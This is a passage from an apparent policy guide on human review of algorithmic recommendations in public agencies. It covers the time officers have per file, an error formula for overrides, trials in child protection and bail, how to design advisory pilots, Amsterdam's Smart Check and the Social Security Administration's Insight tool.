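An officer's job description may allow her to grant a permit against the software's advice, but her manager may ask about every such grant and never about a refusal that followed the advice. Scrutiny of this kind discourages overrides but does not always prevent them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use a tool that scores the risk to each child. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which these staff followed the tool less often when it displayed a wrong score, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval.

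### Minutes per file

Review time is the easiest of these conditions to work out in advance. Say the permit office receives 1,000 applications a week and has four officers, each with 25 hours for files after meetings and phone calls. Together they have 6,000 minutes, or six per file. Opening the documents, recording the decision and sending the letter take four minutes, which leaves two to judge the application.

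Tern's fire plan has about 300 words a page. An officer reading 250 words a minute needs about 17 minutes to reach page 14. Reading that far in every file would take 21 minutes per file and require 14 officers. The office has four, so they can only sign most files without reviewing them, whatever the policy requires.

The office could divide the same hours differently. If the software recommends refusal in 100 of the 1,000 cases, the four officers could spend 21 minutes on each of those and have 3,900 minutes left, or just over four minutes for each of the 900 proposed grants. They would then read every proposed refusal properly and only do the paperwork for the grants. This is probably a better use of their time, provided the regulator stops claiming that a person reviews the grants, some of which will be wrong.

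Under a common rule, an officer who disagrees with the software must write a memo and have it approved, while an officer who agrees clicks once. Suppose each officer has 250 files and 1,500 minutes a week, and a memo takes 20 minutes. An officer who overrides 15 recommendations then spends 300 minutes on memos. She can finish 50 files short, which makes a careful officer look slow, or she can cut her judgement time on every file from two minutes to 48 seconds. Asking for one sentence of reasons in every case, at 30 seconds each, would take her 125 minutes a week and remove the penalty for disagreeing, although officers may soon start pasting in the same sentence.

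Few agencies publish how long their reviews take, but some figures exist for US food benefits, where some states have experienced staff double-check a caseworker's decision before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that reviewers in one state spent under five minutes per case when they checked only the applicant's income, and that timing exercises suggested about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Those reviewers knew which part of the file to look at, so an officer who must judge a whole application in the same time has a harder job.

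### The error formula

Even an officer with enough time will sometimes reject good advice. Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that officers correct, and w the share of right recommendations that officers wrongly overturn. The wrong decisions that remain after review are the errors officers left in place, e(1 − c), plus the errors they introduced, (1 − e)w:

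final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If 100 of 1,000 AI recommendations are wrong, and officers correct 40% of the wrong ones (c) and overturn 3% of the right ones (w), they correct 40 errors and miss 60. They also overturn 27 of the 900 right recommendations. The office therefore issues 87 wrong decisions, and review cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.7%.

If the same officers use better software that makes only 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, they correct 20 of them, leave 30, and overturn an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct ones. Their review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. The officers are no worse at reviewing than before, but they have fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations to wrongly overturn.

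Review lowers the error rate when the corrections outnumber the new errors, that is, when ec > (1 − e)w. Solving for e gives the break-even condition:

e > w / (c + w)

For these officers, the threshold is 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7%. If the software is wrong less often than that, the office would make fewer errors by always following its advice.

| Software's error rate | Final error after review (c = 40%, w = 3%) | Override rate | Lowest c at which review breaks even (w = 3%) |
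|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10.4% | 12% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 4.85% | 57% |
| 2% | 4.14% | 3.74% | None |

At a 2% error rate, officers who caught every mistake would still add more errors than they removed if they overturned 3% of the correct recommendations. Upgrading the model will probably change both c and w, so a regulator has to measure them again after each upgrade. Officers who see an error once a week may check less carefully than officers who see one every hour, which would lower c, and their greater trust may also lower w.

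The override rate alone does not show whether review helps. It adds the overrides that correct errors, ec, to those that introduce them, (1 − e)w, whereas the benefit of review is the first minus the second. For example, two offices might each handle 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Officers in the first office correct 40 errors and introduce 27, while those in the second correct 13 and introduce 54. Both offices have an override rate of 6.7%, but the first issues 87 wrong decisions and the second issues 141.

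The break-even condition is met when more than half of the overrides are right. In the better office about 60% are, and in the worse one about 19%. A regulator can estimate this share by having senior officers decide a sample of the overridden cases afresh, without seeing the AI's output. Their answers are called reference decisions. To estimate c, the senior officers must also decide a sample of the cases in which the original officer agreed with the AI, because those contain the missed errors. This takes more work, since 100 such cases in the better office would contain only about six missed errors.

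The formula assumes two possible outcomes, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. With Dunmore's fine, an officer could replace a wrong £8,000 with an equally wrong £3,000, which would raise the override rate without correcting the error. The formula also gives every error the same weight. In the 5% example, officers correct 20 errors and introduce 28.5, so review would still do more good than harm if each corrected error was over 1.4 times as serious as each new one. That could easily be true if officers mostly overturn wrongful refusals and their own errors are mostly permits granted with one condition too few.

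Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), US law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, including treating the applicant with dignity, taking responsibility, explaining the outcome, slowing the process down, and keeping it running when the software fails. They warn lawmakers against adding a human to fix whatever the machine does badly without asking how the two will work together. An officer who leaves the error rate unchanged may still be worth keeping because Tern can phone her. The regulator should then justify her position on that ground and stop presenting her as a check on accuracy.

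### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents and divided them into three groups by the kind of human oversight they call for. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress human discretion, ten of them about US risk tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Seven require human input to be "meaningful". In the formula's terms, these policies assume that c is high and w is low, and Green found that they rarely cite evidence for this.

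He objects to each approach. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal human signature, and most government algorithms that cause public outcry already leave the final decision to a person. A right to human intervention afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Discretion helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, and most studies he reviews suggest that they can't. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges, by contrast, often order a defendant detained when a risk tool recommends release.

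Officers can both defer too much and override too much. If they cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, they will accept many wrong ones (a low c) and override many correct ones (a high w).

Green argues that the usual requirements for "meaningful" review either exist already or don't work. Judges and caseworkers have long had the authority to disagree with the software. In the experiments he cites, explanations of the software's output did not help people use it better and sometimes led them to trust wrong advice more. Instructions to verify the output do not eliminate automation bias.

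This argument rests on an older observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The argument is strong for a risk score that draws on thousands of past cases, but weaker for Tern's fire wall, because anyone who reads page 14 knows something that the software missed. Green's pessimism therefore applies less to reviews in which the officer has, and uses, information that the software lacks.

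Green also argues that human oversight protects the agency more than the public. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work and insisted that the technology had not failed. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had not chosen to buy the system. Green thinks that agency leaders and vendors should answer for such choices, and that requiring human review lets them shift the blame to the person with the least control.

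A 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, challenged several optimistic assumptions about human oversight of automated decision-making. One was that a person overseeing a system will notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than full automation, for uses of algorithms above some threshold of risk. Before using an algorithm, an agency would first have to justify it in writing. It would have to show that the use crosses no red line, such as a ban on police facial recognition, that the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection, and that the decision does not need more individual judgement than software can support. If the agency planned to rely on human review, it would also have to produce evidence that people can do the reviewing, from experiments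 with members of the public and then with its own staff. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. His model for a local version is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

Under this scheme, a trustworthy algorithm could mostly or wholly handle decisions that need little discretion, which would probably include renewing a licence for a fixed fee. A person should decide alone where discretion matters and the algorithm is poor. People also make all other decisions themselves unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The officer would therefore decide on Tern's permit herself unless the regulator proved that the software helps her.

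The proposal would be hard for a small permit office to carry out, because it has no researchers and few officers to experiment on. Green says less about a second drawback, which is that if an algorithm would have helped, people suffer while the agency gathers its evidence. The best trial of such a tool in social services suggests that this harm can occur.

### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For households chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether child protection staff would remove the child from home within two years. Using the score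 was optional, but the teams looked it up in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured the results in hospital records. On an index of six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment, children in the group with scores did better by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). By comparison, children whom the county removed from home differed from all the others by 0.46 standard deviations on the index. Injury admissions in the group with scores fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). They found no clear effect on how often people reported the same children again.

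The teams appear to have made better choices about which families to investigate within each level of risk. They did not investigate more families or shift their visits toward children with high scores. The algorithm used a family's history with child protection but not the new allegation. A team member read the caller's account aloud before anyone looked up the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score reduced the time workers spent searching old records and let them focus more on what had changed in the family.

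The result is encouraging for advisory mode, but it comes from one county, and the main effect is small and only just significant. The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate from their data that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate depends on modelling rather than a direct comparison.

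### Admissions officers and judges

In the college-admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, every officer saw applicants' ranks from an AI model. The researchers built two models for a selective US university, trained on slightly different years of past applications and about equally accurate. Each model ranked applicants from 1 to 10, and for each applicant the researchers chose at random which model's rank to show. The two models gave different ranks to 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

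If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants randomly assigned the higher of their two scores would have been admitted more often. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model they saw. Places were scarce, though, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when the officers saw the lower score. A rough 95% interval around the estimate runs from −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the data do not exclude an increase of around a quarter in an applicant's chances.

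The experiment also cannot show whether the officers caught errors, because an officer who ignored the score would have produced the same result as one who weighed it wisely. If an officer ignores the software, c and w in the formula depend entirely on how good the officer is without it.

Judges seem to ignore advice from risk tools fairly often. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on these tools in bail, sentencing and parole, and found modest effects at most. One meta-analysis it cites pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants awaiting trial. The court followed the tool's recommendations in 70% of the cases where it had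 them, and its rate of mistaken decisions did not differ significantly between cases with and without them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. They also see no evidence that judges rely on it too much, and cite a study from Virginia in which its influence faded over time. The trial provides limited support for the larger claim because, as Grimon and Mills point out, it evaluated only one judge. Its 1,891 cases give a fair picture of that judge's habits but little evidence about how other judges behave.

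The trial still illustrates why the override rate misleads. An override rate of around 30% looks like vigorous human oversight, but the advice did not improve the judge's decisions. A later analysis found that the tool's recommendations would have led to more mistakes than the judge made unaided, so human review was worth having compared with using the software alone.

### Experiments with civil servants

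Courts and universities differ from licensing offices, so experiments with ordinary officials are useful. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2022, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third were civil servants. Participants considered a hypothetical decision in which a prediction conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts.

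Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the experts in any of the three experiments. This is evidence against the idea that people are especially prone to defer to machines. But participants could have trusted both sources too much, so the result does not show that they resisted bad advice. A one-off exercise on a hypothetical case also provides little evidence about how officers treat advice after reviewing many files in a week.

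Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about an ethnic group. Participants in the second experiment did, whether the advice came from an algorithm or from experts. The civil servants did not, and the researchers suspect that a recent scandal had made them wary. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. If the researchers are right, an agency's measured c and w may reflect recent news as well as training, and could change as people forget the scandal.

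### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between Green and the field studies arises because they make different comparisons. The error formula measures whether a person improves on the software. The Colorado trial and the bail trial tested whether the software improves on the person, and their results differed. The admissions experiment tested whether a change in the advice changes the decision. The Dutch experiments tested whether people treat a machine's advice differently from an expert's. A regulator could get an encouraging result on one of these tests and a bad result on another.

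The setting also affects how well people review AI advice. The Colorado workers heard the current allegation, which the algorithm did not have, and discussed each case as a group until they agreed. The algorithm gave them a score but did not tell them to investigate. A single officer who sees "refuse" at the top of her screen, and has the same documents as the software and less time to read them, has none of these advantages. Extra information does not guarantee good overrides, however. In a study of 62 bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, some judges beat the algorithm by giving weight to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address was little help in judging the risk.

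Lee and colleagues cite some direct evidence, an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. That pattern would make c low where a regulator is counting on it to be high.

### Carrying the results over to language models

These experiments tested scores and short recommendations, many from fairly simple statistical models. None tested a language model that summarises a file or drafts a refusal, so a regulator should not assume their effect sizes apply to one. Some of the mechanisms probably carry over.

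Officers tend to read a summary instead of the file, whereas a risk score still leaves them the file to read. If Tern's officer learns about the fire plan only from the software's summary, she loses the independent information that seems to have helped the Colorado workers. But she can check a summary's statements against the original documents, which she can't do with a risk score, so officers may catch more errors of commission in generated text. This check doesn't help with omissions, such as a missing fire wall, because the summary contains no statement to compare.

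Language models also give fluent reasons with every recommendation. Green cites experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in algorithmic advice even when the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. A well-written paragraph on boundary distances could have the same effect on an officer who has only two minutes to review it.

Licensing also provides less feedback than bail. Researchers can study bail decisions because a released defendant either appears in court or does not. When an officer wrongly refuses a recycling yard's application, no comparable event follows, so neither she nor her regulator learns about the mistake unless Tern appeals or somebody makes a reference decision. Officers therefore have little chance to learn which recommendations to distrust.

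### Changes to the review process

The change with the best experimental support is to have officers record a provisional decision before they see the AI's. Green cites two laboratory studies in which prompts of this kind, known as cognitive forcing functions, improved how people used algorithmic advice. In one of them, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but that participants liked the most effective designs least. The change saves the regulator little of an officer's time, because she has to read the file to form her own view first. It may suit the 100 proposed refusals in Tern's permit office better than the full 1,000 applications.

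Training has weaker support. In the research that Green reviews, it reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations have the worst record of the common remedies, and showing people how a model works can make them less likely to spot its errors. This is a problem for laws and guidance that treat the officer's understanding of the system as a main safeguard. Regulators still have other reasons to disclose how their software works, since applicants, auditors and courts need to know.

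Green wrote that rules making officers justify an override in writing or get approval for it still needed evaluation. Group discussion looks promising. Grimon and Mills found that the algorithm reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it, but they did not assign team sizes at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

Software could also point reviewers to a specific discrepancy instead of recommending an outcome. So far the evidence for this comes from simulation. Chohlas-Wood used US audit data on food benefits to compare three ways of choosing what to double-check before a state pays. A risk model can rank whole cases, a language model can flag particular mismatches, such as a wage that differs from the payslip, or a state can combine the two. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the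 benefit costs. Of the 27 jurisdictions above that threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, the risk model alone 25 and the flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and the risk model succeeded, the risk model typically required about seven times as much review time.

These savings depend on figures that Chohlas-Wood assumed. In the simulation, the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, 80% of its flags are right, and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors it flags. Reviewers would therefore fix 64% of the visible errors (80% of 80%). Checking a flag takes five minutes, while searching one category of the file, such as income, takes ten and succeeds half the time. False flags waste reviewers' time but never lead them to change a correct payment, so w is zero.

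That last assumption is generous, but the idea would still work without it. Out of 100 flags, 80 would be right, and reviewers would fix 64 errors. Even if they wrongly acted on a third of the 20 false flags, they would change only about seven correct payments to incorrect ones. Flags help because they direct reviewers to a small group of items that are mostly wrong and away from the much larger group that is right.

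The flags miss some errors. A language model cannot, for example, flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. When Chohlas-Wood varied the kinds of error the model could detect, the number of jurisdictions that flags alone brought below 6% ranged from 14 to 27. In the combined method, reviewers check only the flags in a flagged case, so an officer could resolve a trivial mismatch and miss a serious one. Chohlas-Wood calls the reliability of such flags an open question. He recommends first comparing them with human assessments, then running pilots that measure how quickly and accurately reviewers resolve them in their normal work.

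## How an advisory pilot is designed

A regulator can compare software with officers in shadow mode, where the officers decide without seeing its output. The regulator has to run the software in advisory mode, where officers see the output, to learn how they use it. Many pilots need both modes, because accurate software can make officers' decisions worse and mediocre software can improve them.

### What each mode can prove

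Suppose Tern's permit office runs its software in shadow mode on 1,000 applications, and the officers reach the same outcome as the software in 850 of them, an agreement rate of 85%. Neither side influenced the other, so this is a fair comparison of independent judgements. However, the agreement rate does not show who was right in the other 150 cases, and it includes any cases where both were wrong. The office should also have two officers decide some of the same files separately. If they agree with each other only 88% of the time, 85% is a respectable figure for the software.

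The office then shows officers the recommendation on another 1,000 applications, and agreement rises to 95%. If the two sets of applications are alike, seeing the recommendation led officers to agree with it in about 100 more cases, on balance, than they otherwise would have. The rise in agreement does not establish whether the changed decisions were better.

To see why, suppose that every decision is either a grant or a refusal, so exactly one side is right in each of the 150 disagreements, and that the software is right in 90 of them and the officers in 60. At best, the 100 changed decisions include all 90 in which the software was right and 10 in which it was wrong, and the office makes 80 fewer errors. At worst, they include all 60 in which the officers were right and 40 in which the software was right, and the office makes 20 more errors, although agreement is 95% in both cases.

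Officers who see the advice may also agree because they never formed a view of their own. If a regulator runs the software only in advisory mode and finds 95% agreement, that figure partly measures the officers' deference, so it isn't enough to show that the software can decide alone. If the regulator plans to keep the officers, advisory mode is still the right test, because it measures the accuracy of the process that applicants will face.

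### The question and the comparison

A pilot needs a more specific question than whether the AI works. The permit office could ask whether officers who see the recommendation refuse fewer qualified applicants than officers do now, without granting more permits to unqualified ones. If it hopes to remove the officer eventually, it should ask how many errors of each kind the software would make alone.

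Some tasks are not ready for a pilot. The US legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, list four preconditions for automating a government task with machine learning:

- enough money, skilled staff and computing power to build, test and oversee the system
- a goal precise enough to express mathematically, including how much of one aim to give up for another
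- a large amount of data on similar past cases
- a close enough match between those data and the cases the system will handle

They consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient. Tern's application might fail two of them, because "acceptable fire risk" is not a mathematical goal and few past applicants had fire walls. An agency that buys a ready-made language model needs fewer past cases for training, but it still needs enough to test the model.

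If a task roughly meets the preconditions, Coglianese and Lai would have the agency ask whether the software improves on the status quo, first in the accuracy, speed, cost and consistency of the work, and then in its effects on applicants and society. This is fairer than demanding perfection, because existing processes can be poor. In the US food benefits programme, nearly half of all refusals in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice, according to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024). Improving on a poor process may still not be enough when an error could be disastrous, as in Coglianese and Lai's example of automatically licensing commercial pilots.

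The office therefore has to measure its own error rate, which it may never have done. It should also compare the software with cheaper changes, such as adding a question about fire walls to the form, which might have saved Tern more reliably than any model.

### Choosing and assigning cases

Martin and colleagues argue that AI systems especially need testing in real use, because it is hard to predict how well they will perform and how they will fail. The office should draw the test cases at random from all incoming applications, including those from the busy season. If officers choose which applications to run through the software, they may pick tidy ones. Testing on old closed files is convenient, but the files may predate a rule change, and their outcomes include past officers' mistakes.

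Coglianese and Lai suggest running the algorithm "in tandem with human decision-makers" for a period, which could describe either mode. The office can combine the two by having the software make a recommendation on every application and showing it to the officer for a random half (advisory mode) but not for the rest (shadow mode). Once the office knows the right answers, it can calculate the error rates of the software alone, officers alone and officers with advice. Because the split is random, a difference between the halves is unlikely to come from harder cases or a new manager.

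A weakness of this design is that an officer who learns from Monday's advice to look at boundary distances will also look at them on Tuesday, when the advice is hidden, so the two halves will become more alike. The office could instead assign each officer to one condition, but with only four officers, one careless one could decide the result. Officers who know they are in a pilot may also check more carefully than they will two years later.

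### Reference decisions

The office needs reference decisions against which to score the software and the first officers. Senior officers should make these decisions from the complete file, without seeing the software's output or the first officer's decision. Two of them should decide each case separately, with a third settling any differences, and the office should report how often the two differed. If they disagree in 8% of cases, a one-point difference between the software's score and the first officers' score may mean little.

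The US Social Security Administration, which decides claims for disability benefits, has had this difficulty on a large scale. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites wide disparities between the agency's judges that appeared to come from subjective factors, and adds that the share of decisions its appeals body sends back can also depend on who reviews them. The appeals body responded by defining a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. It also mapped about 2,000 possible types of decision onto a decision tree. A permit office needs something much shorter, but it should write down what makes a refusal correct before anyone scores the software.

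Reference decisions take a lot of senior officers' time, so it helps to know which cases need them. When the software and an officer independently agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. The senior officers can learn which is more accurate by deciding only the 150 disagreements. To learn how accurate either one is, they must also decide a random sample of the 850 agreements.

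### Counting wrongful grants and wrongful refusals

Many licensing offices grant most applications, which makes overall agreement a poor measure. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 applicants qualify and 50 do not. A system that always recommends a grant is right 95% of the time without examining any applications. The table compares it with a system that does examine them.

| Result for 1,000 applications | System that always grants | System that examines applications |
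|---|---|---|
| Correct grants | 950 | 910 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 40 |
| Correct refusals | 0 | 40 |
| Wrongful grants | 50 | 10 |
| Agreement with reference decisions | 95% | 95% |

The first system approves every dangerous yard. The second stops 40 of the 50, but also refuses 40 operators who should have had a permit. A regulator might reasonably prefer either, depending on what it licenses (landfills or hairdressers, for example), but it cannot use the 95% figure to choose between them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0 for the first system and about 0.59 for the second. Kappa can therefore be used to detect the system that always grants, but not to determine who bears the errors.

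### How many cases a pilot needs

A test that finds no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 300 cases, the office can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1% (3/300; the exact bound is slightly lower). A single error among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 cases with no errors.

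The cases must be independent, because 50 applications that one company submits from the same template provide much less information than 50 unrelated ones. The 300 cases must also include enough of each kind of recommendation. If the software recommends refusal in one application out of ten, 300 random applications contain only about 30 proposed refusals, and finding no errors in those 30 still leaves an upper bound of nearly 10% on the error rate for refusals. The office should therefore sample proposed refusals and proposed grants separately, and weight the results by how common each is when it reports an overall error rate.

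Comparing officers with and without advice takes more cases than ruling out a high error rate. Suppose the advice would cut their error rate from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs reference decisions on about 430 cases in each half of the pilot. If the advice would cut the rate only from 10% to 8.7%, it needs about 7,900 in each half. A small regulator may never be able to demonstrate so small an improvement, and it should not claim to have done so with a pilot of 200 cases.

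Random sampling will also usually miss rare catastrophic errors. If the software makes one in every 10,000 applications, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. So the office needs to deliberately select dangerous or difficult cases, such as a forged insurance certificate, a banned operator applying under a new company name, or a site plan that contradicts the fire plan. Experienced officers and past appeals are good sources of these cases. The results show whether the software can fail in a particular way but not how often it will, so the office must exclude them when it calculates the error rate.

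An advisory pilot can also test the officers by giving them invented applications with deliberately wrong recommendations. No real applicant loses anything if an officer follows the bad advice.

### Results by group

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If only 30 of the 300 error-free cases came from rural applicants, the pilot supports a claim that the error rate is under 1% overall, but only that it is under about 10% for rural applicants. The office must either sample more rural cases or say that it doesn't know whether the rural error rate is as low as the overall rate.

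It must also decide what equal treatment means before it sees the results. Amsterdam faced this choice with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, gives these figures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
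|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not worth investigating whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. When groups differ in how often their applications really merit investigation, a model generally can't equalise all these measures. The city chose the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For licences, the closest equivalent of the third measure may matter more. This is the share of qualified applicants in each group whom the regulator wrongly refuses, and a qualified applicant would want it to be the same in every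 group.

### Stopping rules and publication

The US memorandum on federal AI use restricts the scale and duration of the pilots it exempts, which limits how many people a bad system can harm. A regulator also needs a rule for stopping a pilot early, and should set it before the pilot starts, when nobody has results to defend.

Suppose the permit office would tolerate 2% of its proposed refusals being wrong. It could have senior officers check the first 100 before any letter goes out, and stop the pilot at the fifth wrongful refusal. This rule would stop a sound pilot, with a true error rate of 2%, about 5% of the time, and would stop one with a true rate of 8% about 91% of the time. A single very serious error, such as granting a permit to a yard that has no fire plan and is next to a school, could justify stopping at once. The office should also commit to reopening earlier decisions that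 the same fault may have affected.

Coglianese and Lai want agencies to publish their validation data and to consider outside review or auditing. Publishing the pilot's plan in advance matters just as much, because otherwise a regulator can measure accuracy, speed and staff satisfaction and report only what improved. The results should include the number of cases, both kinds of error and any changes to the software during the test.

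### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Two public benefits programmes show how such tests have gone in practice, though neither involved licences or fines. Like licensing and enforcement agencies, benefits offices decide many similar cases under detailed rules, but their applicants are often poorer and more vulnerable than a waste company.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model scored each new welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those above a set score. It advised on whom to investigate and never refused a claim. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. An investigation was itself a burden, since officials could demand bank records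 or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them.

Amsterdam first ran the model on welfare applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and had experts re-examine the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants, which was close to shadow mode. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as Western ones. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The developers then reweighted past cases in the training data until the model's gap by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests, the revised model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment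 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

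The excess flags probably arose because Coglianese and Lai's fourth precondition was not met. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low for real applicants, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

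Part of the gap may have been chance. If the model flagged 14% of the 1,600 applications, twice the caseworkers' usual share, it produced about 224 flags. About 112 of those would be wrong if half were, in line with the city's record of finding nothing in more than half of its investigations. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would then mean roughly 62 wrongly flagged women and 50 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The true counts may differ, but 1,600 applications leave few in each category once the city divides them by outcome and group.

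The published accounts also differ on how the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both could be right if staff could see the model's label when they checked flagged applications and no separate group screened applications without it. If the city had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone, it could have measured which process wrongly flagged more people and in which groups. Instead, it returned to a process its own analysis had found biased, without knowing whether the model was worse.

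The pilot still served its purpose, because the city found a fault that its earlier tests had missed, and then stopped. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city had set two criteria, fairness and better detection than caseworkers, but neither account reports a numerical limit for them, so stopping became a political judgement.

A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the pilot since March 2022, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It had persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but not to cancel the pilot. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

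Amsterdam was unusually open about the failure. It gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. But in its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists the model as out of use and still claims that the model picks out applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The city made those claims before the live pilot, and a regulator elsewhere could easily mistake them for the pilot's results.

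### Insight at the Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration's Insight software reads a draft disability decision and checks it for about 30 possible quality problems. For example, it can compare an age-related rule cited in the draft with the claimant's date of birth. The agency never meant Insight to decide claims, and the software does not recommend an outcome or a remedy. Staff see an on-screen reminder to treat its alerts as a starting point for their own analysis.

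In early 2017, the agency offered Insight to some of its appeals staff, who could choose whether to use it. The agency found that the tool did not slow their work, and a large majority of users who answered a survey considered its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. The agency extended the software to all appeals staff late that year and to hearings staff in late 2018.

Relying on volunteers was a reasonable way to find out whether people would use the tool, but it provided weak evidence that decisions improved. Staff who volunteer for new software may already be more careful or more comfortable with computers than other staff, and Glaze and colleagues do not report any random assignment. They cite internal studies that link Insight to better work and faster processing, but acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. That acknowledgment is somewhat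 more credible because Glaze created Insight and another of the four authors helped run the office that introduced it.

In a stronger test, the agency would show alerts on a random half of the drafts, and senior reviewers working without Insight would then compare the quality of the finished decisions. Counting the decisions that appeals staff sent back would bias the comparison in favor of the alerts, because those staff use Insight too. They would be especially good at finding the faults that Insight detects, which would already have been fixed in the drafts with alerts.

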